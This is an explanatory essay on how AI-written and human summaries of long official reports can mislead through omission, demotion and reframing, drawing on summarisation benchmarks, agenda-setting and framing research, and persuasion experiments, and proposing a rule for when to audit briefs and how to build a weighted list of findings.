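# How AI Summaries Change What Stands Out in Institutional Briefing Documents

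## What a briefing summary selects, and how it can mislead without a false statement

A briefing document is a short text that prepares a decision-maker to act without reading the full source. For example, a minister might go into a cabinet meeting with two pages on a 300-page inquiry report, or a committee member might have one page on a day of hearings. Officials and researchers have long written these documents themselves, but they now often leave the first draft, or the whole job, to a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues.

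A summary can mislead by stating something the source does not support. It can also mislead when every sentence in it is true, because the writer, human or machine, has room for only some of the source's findings. A reader who never opens the source is unlikely to notice either problem.

### How many people open the long version

According to the United Nations' *Report of the Mandate Implementation Review* (2025), the UN Secretariat published more than 1,100 reports in 2024. Those for the UN's main political bodies averaged around 11,300 words, about a third over the recommended limit. Nearly 65 per cent of the reports had fewer than 2,000 downloads, while the top 5 per cent had at least 5,500. Two thousand downloads is still about ten for each of the 193 member states, so the figure does not prove that delegates ignore the reports. The UN also cautions that download counts alone are not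 enough to judge whether a report is useful.

In *Which World Bank Reports Are Widely Read?*, Doemeland and Trevino (2014) traced 1,611 of the Bank's policy reports from fiscal years 2008 to 2012. More than 31 per cent were never downloaded, about 13 per cent were downloaded at least 250 times, and almost 87 per cent were never cited. The World Bank pointed out on its development blog that the clients who commissioned these reports do read them. That defence is fair for a report with one client but weaker for the 49 per cent whose stated aims included informing public debate.

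Neither set of numbers measures how many people read a report, because a file may never be opened and one copy may be shared across a whole ministry. Still, the figures suggest that a long official report tends to have few readers outside the group that commissioned it, and that many of the people who know its contents probably know them from something shorter.

### How a model gets from a long text to a short one

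The software cuts the source into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It puts them into the model's context window, the stretch of text that the model can process at one time, together with an instruction such as "summarise this report in 500 words for the minister". From everything in the window the model computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one of the likely ones and adds it to the end, and the model computes again, until the summary is complete. In symbols, the probability of a summary $S$ with tokens $s_1, \ldots, s_T$, given a source $X$, is

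$$p(S \mid X) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(s_t \mid X, s_{<t})$$

where $s_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already on the page.

A finding gets into the summary if, at some point in the writing, a sentence about it is a likely continuation. This procedure doesn't require the model to first list the findings, weigh them and decide which to leave out. Reasoning models write intermediate notes before they answer, and this seems to help. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two DeepSeek models on the same conversations. R1, which reasons in this way, kept 71.7 per cent of the key facts, and V3, which does not, kept 60.1 per cent.

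When a source is too long for a model's context window, the model has to summarise it in chunks. *BookAsSumQA* (2025), a paper on summarising books, describes the two usual methods. In hierarchical merging, the model summarises each chunk separately and then merges the summaries. In incremental updating, it keeps one running summary and revises it chunk by chunk. With either method, a finding can be dropped at more than one stage, and the model may never process a caveat in chapter nine together with the claim in chapter two that it qualifies. Whether a text has to be split depends on the size of the window. In *CourtPressGER* (2025), a study of press releases about German court decisions, models with large windows took in a whole judgment at once, while smaller models had to work in chunks. An average UN report fits comfortably into the window of a current model. A year of hearing transcripts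 may not, so anyone who commissions a summary of one should ask which method the tool uses.

A length limit would force a choice even on a perfect summariser. Gong, Sur and colleagues (2026), in *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization*, borrow the mathematics of data compression to show this. They break a source into $N$ assertions and turn each into a question. If a summary lets its reader answer $k$ of the questions, its loss is $N-k$. Each assertion also has a price, the number of words needed to state it. With the prices in ascending order, $R_1 \le R_2 \le \ldots \le R_N$, the fewest words that can keep $k$ assertions are

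$$R(N-k) = \sum_{l=1}^{k} R_l$$

Suppose an 11,300-word report contains 120 separate findings and each takes 25 words to state. A 500-word brief has room for only 20 of them, so even a skilled summarizer must leave out the other 100.

If the formula counts every finding equally, a summary can fit in the most findings by choosing those that take the fewest words to state. It might keep "The programme cost 12 million" and drop the longer explanation of why that figure might double. Gong and colleagues therefore sort the questions into levels, from main points down to detail, and test whether a summary keeps the most important material before including the rest. They used a language model, GPT-5.2, to build those levels, so the standard of importance depends partly on the model's judgement. It also follows the emphasis of the source's author.

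The details a summary should include depend on the reader's task. *LLMs In The Public Sector* (2025) in ETHOS, the journal of Singapore's Civil Service College, describes a case worker who reads a summary of a client's history. If the summary leaves out that the client supports a relative with a severe chronic illness, the case worker may misjudge how much time and money the client has. A summary for another task could omit that detail.

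### Omission, demotion and reframing

Salience is how prominent a piece of information is in a text. It depends on whether the information is included, where it appears, how much space it gets and how it is worded. A summary can shift salience in three ways, which an invented case illustrates. An audit office reports that a flood agency finished 46 of its 50 barriers on schedule. The office's inspectors also found cracks in three barriers, including one that protects a hospital, and called for repairs before winter.

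Omission means the summary leaves out a finding from the source. Here, the brief includes the 46 out of 50 figure but not the cracks.

Demotion means keeping a finding but placing it lower, or giving it less space, than its importance warrants. For example, the cracks appear in the last of nine bullet points, after the staffing figures and the agency's new website.

Reframing keeps a finding but changes its tone, certainty, scope or implied remedy. For example, the brief reads "inspectors identified maintenance needs at three barriers". This is hard to call false, since a cracked barrier does need maintenance, but it makes an urgent repair sound like routine upkeep.

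The borders are not always sharp. Leaving out "before winter" omits a deadline and also changes how urgent the remaining sentence sounds. For the minister the effect is much the same in all of these versions: the hospital is not on the list of things to ask about. (Research on agenda-setting deals with this influence over which issues people consider important, as distinct from what they think about them.)

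A summary can mislead even when every word is copied from the source. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, studied programs that only select passages. They asked people to check 1,600 such summaries, which 16 systems had made from 100 news articles, and 30.3 per cent had at least one fault that could mislead. In one, about an expedition to remove rubbish from Mount Everest, "More than 200 climbers have died" was followed directly by "to clean up the trash", although the climbers in the article had died trying to reach the summit. Most of the faults were of this type, with a pronoun or connecting word cut off from its context. In a further 4.9 per cent of the summaries, the pronouns and connections were in order but the choice of passages still gave readers a wrong impression. These rates should not be applied to today's language models, which are newer than the systems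 tested.

### Faithfulness and coverage

Two measures keep these problems apart. Faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports the content of the summary. Coverage is the share of the source's findings that appear in the summary. As fractions:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{statements in the summary that the source supports}}{\text{all statements in the summary}}$$

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{findings of the source that appear in the summary}}{\text{all findings of the source}}$$

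Faithfulness measures the share of a summary's claims that the source supports, so a missing finding never enters the calculation. Coverage measures the share of the source's findings that appear in the summary. If a source has 40 findings and a brief accurately reports ten of them, the brief scores 100 per cent on faithfulness and 25 per cent on coverage. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that an omission is hard to check because it leaves no passage in the summary to inspect, even when the missing item is a decision or a condition on which the meaning depends.

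Zhou and colleagues measured the faithfulness and completeness of AI summaries. They had 28 models summarise 1,800 conversations, from short chats to meetings and film scripts, and compared the 50,400 summaries with lists of key facts. Overall faithfulness ranged from 91.0 to 96.4 per cent across the models, while overall completeness ranged from 42.2 to 81.7 per cent. The meeting transcripts, which averaged about 10,000 tokens and eight speakers, are the study's closest match to an official hearing.

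| Model, on meeting transcripts | Coverage | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.7% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.6% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 36.5% | 97.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.2% | 97.9% |

On faithfulness nobody could tell these four apart in daily use. On coverage, GPT-5 kept more than twice as many key facts as DeepSeek-V3.

A low coverage score may partly reflect a model's tendency to be brief, because the instruction was only "Summarize the above conversation", with no length or purpose. The scores also depend on lists of key facts that a language model drew up, and people ruled only on the items it had marked as doubtful on a second pass. The human judges agreed only moderately well on those items (a Cohen's kappa of 0.60, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance), which shows that choosing the key facts also takes judgement. Newer models are already in use and may well cover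 more, but a high faithfulness score will not show whether they do.

*TrueBrief* (2026), a paper on summarising with small models, reports that faithfulness falls as summaries get longer, because each added statement is another chance of error. An office that chose its tool on faithfulness alone would therefore tend to favour the one that leaves the most out. To counter this, the paper averages faithfulness with a completeness score.

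There is evidence that summaries lose some kinds of information more than others, which makes their low coverage matter more. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had language models condense 300 management commentaries from the quarterly filings of large American companies into a fixed number of bullet points. Caveats, comparisons and other context made up 25 per cent of the facts in the filings but 9 per cent of those in the summaries. Two other models then judged each company's prospects as bearish, neutral or bullish, once from the filing and once from the summary. Their judgement changed in 31.5 per cent of cases when the summary came from a plain prompt, compared with 7.0 per cent when the same two models read the full filing again.

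The team then took the summaries that had changed the verdict and added back some of the missing facts, leaving the existing sentences as they were. This restored the original verdict in 37 per cent of cases, compared with 16 to 19 per cent when the team added the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts. The experiment is fairly direct evidence that leaving out true context can alter a conclusion, although most of the changed verdicts stayed changed. The readers were also models, and human analysts might have allowed for missing caveats or asked for them.

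### Human summaries select too

An abstract leaves out most of its paper, and whoever writes an executive summary decides what a busy reader should take away. When several parties have a stake in the result, they may negotiate over that choice. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, publishes a summary for policymakers with each of its reports. According to *Prolepsis and Rendering Futures in Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Reports*, this summary is the part that most people read and the press most often reports. Governments approve it sentence by sentence, in session with the scientists. They have to agree that it is consistent with the full report, but they can bargain over what it covers.

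*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared the drafts of eight IPCC summaries for policymakers with the final texts. All eight grew, by 17 to 53 per cent, but unevenly. In one summary on cutting emissions, the section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233, and three figures showing emissions by region or income group were removed. In another, on physical science, the findings on an apparent pause in warming, which the press had already covered, grew from 54 words to 128. Most revisions were less political than these. In the one summary that the researchers followed change by change, scientists made 598 of the 886 revisions before the governments met, chiefly for clarity, rigour and explanation.

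Sometimes the parties cannot agree on what a summary should include. In October 2025 governments failed for the first time to approve a summary of the UN Environment Programme's global outlook, a report of more than 1,200 pages, and the full report came out without its negotiated summary. According to AFP's *Fight over fossil fuels nixes key text of UN environment report* (2025), Saudi Arabia and the United States objected to references to phasing out fossil fuels, and other countries disputed the language on gender, conflict and subsidies.

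Any brief leaves something out, so a fair test of a machine-written brief compares it with one an analyst writes from the same source, with the same word limit and the same statement of what the reader has to decide. The test checks whether the same findings appear in both. If both briefs omit the cracked barrier, the word limit or the instruction is the more likely cause, but if only the model's brief omits it, that is evidence about how the model selects findings.

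Even with a good result on that test, a model's bias may be more consistent than that of a group of analysts. Lee and colleagues found that some of the models they used as summarisers shifted verdicts towards bearish and others towards bullish. Ten analysts have different habits, so some of their biases may cancel out, but a ministry that sends every report through one model gets that model's tilt each time.

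## Deciding whether a summary needs an audit

Checking a brief against a long source takes hours, so an office that produces dozens of briefs a month cannot check them all. How many it should check depends on how much readers' views change with what the writer includes and puts first. If they change little, audits can be rare. Researchers have studied this question since 1968, first with newspapers and television and more recently with AI summaries.

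### Agenda-setting

The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in the early 1960s that the press often fails to tell people what to think, but is "stunningly successful" in telling them what to think about. McCombs and Shaw first tested this idea empirically in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), a study of the 1968 US presidential campaign. They asked uncommitted voters in one community which political problems mattered most, pooled the answers, and compared them with each problem's coverage in the media those voters used. The problems that voters thought most important were the ones with the most coverage. McCombs and Shaw argued that readers judge an issue's importance by the amount of information in a story and by the story's position, cues that are also present in a two-page brief.

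The match could also have arisen because editors cover what their audience already worries about. A comparison at a single moment cannot show which came first, and later studies of the same type gave mixed results.

Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, thought that Cohen's phrase went well beyond the evidence, and they ran two experiments to test cause and effect. They recruited residents of New Haven, Connecticut, through classified advertisements offering $20. For four days, participants watched edited tapes that they believed were the previous evening's network news. The researchers had added real stories about one national problem from an archive and cut other stories to make room. On the day before the first broadcast and the day after the last, participants answered four questions about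 each of eight national problems: how important it was, how much it needed government action, how concerned they were about it, and how often they talked about it. The answers gave each problem a score between 4 and 20.

In the first experiment, 13 people saw four stories about weaknesses in American defence, 18 minutes in all, and 15 people saw none. Defence rose from sixth place to second among the first group and did not move among the others. The second experiment had three groups of 14 or 15. Defence rose from sixth to fourth in the group that saw stories about it, and pollution rose from fifth to second in another. Eight stories about inflation had no effect, probably because participants had already rated inflation 18.5 out of 20 on average.

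The researchers made all their changes in the middle of the broadcast, so the results cover the effects of inclusion and quantity but not any added effect of a lead position. Participants who remembered more of the stories did not raise their scores more than others did, which suggests that asking readers what they recall from a brief is a poor test of whether it influenced them.

The selection of stories also affected how participants judged the president, Jimmy Carter. In the second experiment, the correlation between their ratings of Carter on defence and of Carter overall was 0.88 among those whose news had emphasised defence and 0.53 among the other participants. The figures for pollution were 0.63 and 0.42. Researchers use the term priming for this effect, in which a topic that has recently had attention carries more weight in an overall judgement. A minister who has mostly read about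 a flood agency's schedule may therefore judge the agency by its schedule. The first experiment's results were less consistent, and for Carter's competence the difference was the opposite of what priming predicts.

These experiments were very small. The researchers assigned whole viewing sessions to a condition, rather than individual people, so they had fewer independent observations than participants. Dropouts in the first experiment forced them to merge the defence sessions, so the two groups also watched at different times of day. They report that two further experiments strongly supported both effects. I would trust the direction of the results more than the number of places an issue climbed.

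### Framing

Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) write in *Agenda-Setting Research* that the field later widened from the prominence of issues to include the prominence of their attributes, which brought it closer to the study of framing. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) writes that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a text, in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. One sentence may do several of these things, though many sentences do none.

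In the invented flood case, a writer who describes the cracked barriers as "maintenance needs" changes the implied cause and remedy as well as the tone. The cracks now sound like ordinary wear, for which nobody is to blame, and the obvious remedy is repairs paid for from next year's maintenance budget.

Entman's best-known example comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people (72 per cent) chose the certain option. When the researchers described the same options by the number of deaths, so that the certain option became "400 people will die", only 22 per cent chose it. Both descriptions are accurate, so either would pass a faithfulness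 check. Language models change the tone of texts they summarise, so an auditor has to check tone as well as accuracy.

Entman also argues that omissions can guide an audience as much as inclusions do, since people who have met only one interpretation have little to compare it with. But in his account salience depends on the reader as well as the text, so a frame in the text does not guarantee an effect. A point that appears once in an obscure place may stand out to a reader whose existing ideas it fits, while another reader may miss a point that is heavily emphasised. A structural engineer would probably notice the word "cracks" in the last of nine bullet points, but a minister in a hurry might not.

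### Limited attention in government

Politicians and senior officials have limited attention, just as citizens do, so they may not notice when a text has pushed something aside, even though sorting information is part of an official's job. In *The Politics of Attention*, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) treat the American policy system as a processor of information and draw on some 50 years of data about what it took up and what it passed over. According to Choice (2006), a review magazine for academic libraries, they argue that policymakers face a flood of signals and that the limits of individuals and institutions cut it down.

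Some of that cutting happens in briefs. If a brief leaves out the cracked barriers, the minister will spend time on them only if somebody else raises them. The book covers how governments set priorities over decades and doesn't measure how one document affects one reader. The closest evidence on that comes from experiments with AI summaries.

### Experiments with AI summaries

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had 12 results in random order: four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. About a fifth of the participants saw only the results. The rest also saw a 100-word summary at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o had written it from the results, with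 instructions to cover only the benefits or only the harms.

Everything in the summary was already on the page, so its effect came from selecting one side and repeating it. The table gives the size of the shift towards the summary's stance, in standard deviations. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Outcome | Benefits summary, compared with none | Harms summary, compared with none | Benefits summary, top compared with middle | Harms summary, top compared with middle |
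|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | 0.25* | 0.27* | 0.10 | 0.17* |
| Intended behaviour | 0.09 | 0.21* | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Support for a policy | 0.04 | 0.23* | −0.02 | 0.07 |

On the six-point attitude scale, each kind of summary moved opinion by about 0.4 points, so people who had read opposite summaries ended up roughly three-quarters of a point apart, a small to moderate effect for 100 words. The harms summaries had a larger measured effect, but the difference between the two stances was not significant, so the experiment does not establish that emphasizing harms persuades more.

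Xu and colleagues found that the presence of a summary mattered more than its position on the page. This gives auditors a reason to look for missing findings before checking the order of the others. It is only a loose guide, because the study moved a whole summary around a page, while demotion in a brief moves one finding within a text.

Benefits summaries had a stronger effect on the attitudes of people who knew less about the topic. For harms summaries, familiarity made no significant difference to attitudes. The setting was artificial. Participants could not click on the results, half finished the study in under five minutes, and they gave their opinions straight after seeing the page.

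A second experiment looked at what happens when people go on to read the source. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, had 278 Americans judge four products from Amazon: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants first saw the seller's description. Half then read an AI summary of customer reviews followed by four actual reviews, and the other half read them in the reverse order. After each step they rated the product and their willingness to buy it on five-point scales. The researchers had rewritten the summaries so that each existed in a positive and a negative version about the same features, and they measured the influence of a source $s$ as

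$$\text{influence}_s = (y_{\text{after}} - y_{\text{before}}) \times v_s$$

where $y$ is the rating and $v_s$ is $+1$ for a positive text and $-1$ for a negative one. A score above zero means that the reader moved in the direction of the text.

On average, the summary moved attitudes by 0.64 points. The researchers' regression implies a shift of about 0.9 points when the summary came before the reviews and about 0.4 when it came after them. A negative summary placed first had the largest effect, about 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 for a positive one. Some of that gap may be due to the seller's description, which probably gave participants a good opinion that had more room to fall than to rise. In about half of all cases, the summary did not change the attitude rating at all.

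Reviews influenced participants about as much when read second as when read first. When the reviews contradicted the summary, participants tended to side with the reviews. So a strong first impression from a summary can still give way once people read the underlying text. This is encouraging for any office where somebody reads the source, although four customer reviews are much easier to read than a 300-page inquiry.

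Participants were not very good at telling what had influenced them. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6 per cent of cases, but it moved their rating more than the reviews did in about 27 to 28 per cent. Wang and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and "helpful" does not mean exactly the same as "influential". Still, the gap is a reason to be cautious when users of AI summaries say they were not swayed, as caseworkers at the UK Home Office have.

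### Evidence that the effect may be small

In both of these experiments, people read the summary because the researchers gave it to them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a slant that people encountered during ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. For eight weeks, one group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, while another had an unmodified chatbot. The third group had the unmodified chatbot and then one openly persuasive conversation.

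Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points, for the single open conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger of chatbots, because chatbots in real life cannot make users sit through an attempt to persuade them.

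This is a serious objection to any claim that slightly skewed briefs will gradually change a ministry's views. Readers of a skewed brief, like users of the covert chatbot, do not know about the slant. On this evidence, the brief would do little to change a view that an official already holds.

But an official can't avoid a brief as easily as a chatbot user can avoid a topic. Reading the brief before a meeting is part of the job, and the whole text is about the matter at hand. The official may also have no view yet, whereas the participants in this experiment started with a view that the chatbot argued against.

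The bigger difference is that Velez and colleagues measured opinions, and a missing finding can do harm without changing anyone's opinion. A minister who never hears about the cracks in the barrier at the hospital may keep the same opinion of the flood agency, but the barrier will still be cracked when winter comes. I would therefore put most of an audit's effort into checking for specific findings that the reader needs in order to act, and less into checking whether the brief leans slightly to one side.

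### Whether officials would respond in the same way

The participants in all these experiments were members of the public with nothing at stake in their answers. Officials differ from them in some ways that could strengthen the effects and in others that could weaken them.

Prior knowledge seems to protect readers. Iyengar and colleagues asked participants to write down their thoughts about each news story they remembered, and counted the objections. People who objected more changed their priorities less, with a correlation of −0.40 across the three groups. Political knowledge was the only strong predictor of how much people objected. Benefits summaries also had a weaker effect on people who knew the topic. An official with ten years in flood defence should therefore be harder to mislead than a participant from an online panel.

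A specialist can object to a one-sided sentence in a summary, but will notice an omission only if they already know the missing fact or have reason to expect it. Experience helps them know what to expect. Someone who has read many audit reports, for example, will wonder why a brief has no inspection results. Experience helps less with an unexpected finding, which may be the most important one in the report.

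Briefs also tend to go from people who know a subject well to more senior people who have to cover many subjects. A minister in the first month of a new post may be closer in knowledge to the lay participants than to the specialist. The lay participants could also read the search results or the reviews, while an official may have only the brief.

On the other hand, officials have colleagues who can help them, while study participants read alone at a screen. An adviser may have heard about the cracks from the inspectors, or an opposition member may ask about them in committee. None of the effect sizes can be applied to a minister's office with any confidence, but little prior knowledge and no sight of the source, the two conditions that made readers more vulnerable, are common there.

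### A rule for choosing

An audit is worth its cost when

$$p \times (1-r) \times L > c$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the brief omits or distorts something that would change the decision, and $r$ is the chance that someone would catch the problem anyway by reading the source. $L$ is the loss from a wrong decision, minus whatever the office could later undo, and $c$ is the cost of the audit. The formula assumes that the audit would find the problem, so it slightly overstates the value of auditing.

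Suppose an audit takes £600 of staff time, the chance of a serious distortion is 5 per cent, and there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody would notice it anyway by reading the source. The audit then pays for itself if a wrong decision would cost more than £15,000. Nobody knows the chance of distortion that precisely for a given brief, but many government decisions would cost so much more than this if they were wrong that the exact figure hardly matters.

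In daily use an office needs something quicker than a calculation:

- Audit the brief if a wrong decision would be serious or hard to reverse, and nobody who can influence the decision will read the source first.
- Audit it also if the source contains dissent or heavy qualification, unless the decision is trivial.
- Leave the other briefs to an occasional spot check, in which someone compares a random sample of them with their sources.

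"Will read the source" should mean that a named person has time to read it before the decision and can reach the decision-maker. Including a copy in the annex does not count. A junior analyst who notices a problem on Thursday can do little if the minister's papers closed on Wednesday.

Dissent gets its own line because a summary can easily understate it. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Govers and colleagues in which AI summaries led people to see polarised social media threads as balanced. Qualifications are at risk too, as Lee and colleagues found with company filings. Someone should check the source for both, which usually takes a few minutes. Minority reports and notes of reservation tend to appear in the table of contents, and a search for "however", "limited evidence" or "did not agree" will find many of the rest.

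Under this rule, the flood brief gets an audit if the minister is about to sign off the agency's winter plan and nobody in the private office has opened the inspectors' report. A summary of a routine staff survey can go out without an audit because the head of the unit will read the full survey anyway.

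## Listing what the summary ought to contain

Once an office has picked a brief to audit, the auditor writes a finding list to compare it with. This is a numbered list of the source's separate findings and qualifications, each weighted by importance. The auditor needs the list because the full source is too long to hold in mind and the brief doesn't show what it leaves out. The auditor reads the brief only after completing the list.

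The order matters because, as in the experiment with Amazon products, a summary sways people more when they read it before the source material. An auditor who reads the brief first may search the source for the findings it mentions, find them, and come to see whatever the brief left out as minor. Making the list beforehand also lets an office judge several briefs, such as a model's and an analyst's, by the same standard.

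### Splitting the source into findings

Take another invented case, an audit of a flood-warning scheme. The scheme has been running in one region, and a minister has to decide whether to extend it to the whole country. An official who must check the minister's brief draws up this list from the audit report. (Lead time is the time between a warning and the flood.)

| | Finding | Weight |
|---|---|---|
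| F1 | Warnings reached 91 per cent of households | 2 |
| F2 | In the two poorest districts they reached only 58 per cent | 3 |
| F3 | Average lead time rose from 4 to 7 hours | 2 |
| F4 | The scheme cost 12 per cent more than its budget | 2 |
| F5 | False alarms doubled | 2 |
| F6 | The lead-time figure rests on three floods (qualifies F3) | 3 |
| F7 | Staff completed their training | 1 |
| F8 | Nobody has tested the backup power at 9 of the 30 stations | 3 |

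Each line holds a single claim, even though the audit report may well give F1 and F2 in one sentence, because summaries often keep part of a sentence and drop the rest. Zeldes, Conhaim and Levine (2026), in *Not Worth Mentioning?*, compared 32 English texts of 16 kinds, from academic articles to podcasts, with five summaries of each. People wrote all five, according to *Expect the Unexpected?* (2026), which draws on the same collection. The study divided sentences into units, mostly single clauses, with an average of 2.28 to a sentence. The summaries left out about 78.5 per cent of the sentences, included 10.7 per cent whole and included 10.8 per cent in part. An auditor who ticks off whole sentences would therefore give full credit for many that the summary only partly reports.

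Splitting every clause is too fine for office use. Splitting those texts produced about one unit for every eight words, so an average UN report of 11,300 words would produce well over a thousand. A workable rule is to give a claim its own line if a summary could keep it while dropping the claims around it, and the reader would lose something as a result. People will still divide the claims differently. *QAPyramid* (2024), which presents a method for scoring summaries, points out that annotators who write the units themselves produce different sets, which makes the scores hard to reproduce. An office can't eliminate this variation, but it can use the same list for every brief it compares.

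Each line of the list should include any figures the summary ought to report. *Sci2Pol* (2025), a study of policy briefs that models wrote from scientific papers, includes an example about removing carbon dioxide from the air. The expert's brief reported the paper's central figures, an additional 0.5 billion tonnes a year by 2030 and 1.9 billion by 2050, and compared them with scenarios for meeting the Paris Agreement. GPT-4o's brief discussed reliance on land-based methods in broad terms and gave no figures. Both briefs might satisfy a vague line about carbon removal, but only the expert's would satisfy one that included the two figures.

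Each qualification gets its own line. If F6 were in brackets after F3, a checker would tick the line for a brief that reported the three extra hours, even if it never mentioned that the figure rests on three floods. Summaries also tend to drop caveats, as the study of company filings showed. The list should show which finding each qualification belongs to, because F6 matters only if the brief mentions lead time. A brief that reports F3 without F6 is more likely to mislead than one that omits both, though omitting both leaves the brief incomplete.

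F8 is easy to overlook because it reports something that nobody did. Untested equipment, missing data and groups that a survey never reached often appear only in a methods chapter or an annex. A list drawn from the executive summary alone may omit them. It will also reflect the choices made in writing that summary, including any bargaining like that behind the IPCC's summaries.

For sources that arrive regularly, an office can start from a template. In *GAVEL*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) scored AI summaries of American civil rights lawsuits against 26 items chosen by experts, such as the filing date, the parties and the remedies sought. Yet 78 per cent of legal experts' own summaries of the same cases also contained facts outside the 26 items, with an average of 6.8 such facts. A template for audit reports would probably list costs, delays and results by district, but it might omit backup power,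 so it needs blank lines at the bottom for other facts. Making a template need not take long. For Dou and colleagues, a biology undergraduate drew up a similar 29-item checklist for medical reviews in eight hours.

### Setting the weights

Three levels of importance are enough. A finding gets a 3 if the reader might decide differently without it, a 2 if it is relevant to the decision but unlikely to change it alone, and a 1 if it is background. In the flood-warning case, F2 gets a 3 because a national scheme built the same way could leave the poorest households without warnings. F8 also gets a 3, because a storm that causes a flood may cut the power too.

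These weights hold for one reader and one decision. A finance official who has to approve the overspend would give F4 a 3, and a manager planning next year's courses might do the same for F7. The same principle appears in a 1999 definition, repeated in *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization* (2018), in which a summary gives the most important information "for a particular user and task".

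The Pyramid method, which Nenkova and Passonneau introduced in 2004, avoids relying on one person's judgement by having several people summarise the same text. A unit's weight is the number of summaries that contain it. *Artemis* (2020) recounts that the inventors noticed new units in every extra summary, which supports the view that different people find different facts important. Zeldes and colleagues found the same pattern in their five summaries, with more claims appearing in only one summary than in two, three, four or all five.

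They also tried to use each claim's position, length and role in the text to predict which claims people had chosen. The predictions were right 73.9 per cent of the time, but always guessing "in none of the summaries" would have been right 72.3 per cent of the time. So none of the simple rules they tried could replace an office's judgement.

Counting summaries can also give too little weight to a finding that matters for the brief. If four out of five colleagues leave out the backup power, F8 gets the lowest weight an included finding can have, even though it may be the finding the minister most needs.

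### Which content language models keep

An official short of time might have a language model weight the items by importance. Whether that is wise depends on how closely the model's weighting matches a reader's. Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*. They asked for shorter and shorter summaries and tracked what remained, assuming that a model drops the least important content first.

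The study used four kinds of text: 200 abstracts of randomised clinical trials, 185 related-work sections from computational linguistics papers, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers, and 90 meeting transcripts. The transcripts averaged about 10,800 words and included parliamentary committee meetings. Thirteen models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama, wrote summaries of up to 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. Each model wrote five summaries at every length. Only the models with large context windows summarised the transcripts.

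To compare summaries of different documents, the researchers needed topics that most texts of the same kind cover. GPT-4o read a sample of the summaries and wrote questions that such texts typically answer, such as what treatment a trial tested. Software grouped questions with the same meaning, and the researchers merged the remaining overlaps by hand. That left 21 questions for the trials, 14 for linguistics, 13 for astrophysics and 10 for the meetings. A small Llama model then answered every question from the full document and split each answer into single claims. Another program checked which of those claims each summary supported.

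The answerability of a question $t$ from a summary $s$ is

$$f(t,s) = \frac{1}{|A_t|} \sum_{a \in A_t} e(a,s)$$

Here $A_t$ is the set of claims in the full answer, $|A_t|$ is the number of those claims, and $e(a,s)$ is 1 if the summary supports claim $a$ and 0 if it does not. If the question is how many households the flood warnings reached, and the full answer consists of F1 and F2, a summary that gives only the 91 per cent scores 0.5. The researchers averaged these scores over all the documents that answer the question, separately for each summary length. A question that still scores well in summaries of 10 or 20 words has high priority for that model.

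The models had a clear order of priority. For the clinical trials, even ten-word summaries included the focus of the study and the condition under treatment, while the study design and statistical significance appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. How common a topic was did not alone determine its priority. Only 26 per cent of the abstracts reported adverse effects, but the summaries of those abstracts mentioned them fairly consistently.

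Each model was also very consistent between runs. Its priorities, averaged over a whole collection of documents, had a mean rank correlation of about 0.98 from one run to another, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. For individual claims, agreement between runs was about 0.75 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement. An office that runs the same report through the same model twice can therefore expect much the same emphasis, but a few facts will appear in only one of the summaries.

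Eighteen experts then rated how important it was for a summary to answer each question, from 1 (leave it out) to 5 (answer it among the first). On average, their ratings correlated at 0.24 with what the models' 200-word summaries contained. The best model, the larger of the two versions of Llama 3.1 in the study, reached 0.35. Some of the examples that Trienes and colleagues give show where the two parted, with all scores on the experts' scale:

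| Question | Priority in the models' summaries | Models' rating when asked | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main outcome (trials) | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Comparison of treatment and control groups (trials) | 3.2 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Significant statistical results (trials) | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Implications and recommendations (trials) | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Limitations (astrophysics) | 1.1 | 3.6 | 2.3 |

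All three physicians who rated the trials gave statistical results the top mark. The summaries emphasized recommendations far more than these results, although one physician wrote that readers should draw such conclusions themselves. A minister might well prefer the models' emphasis, since ministers often have to accept or reject recommendations.

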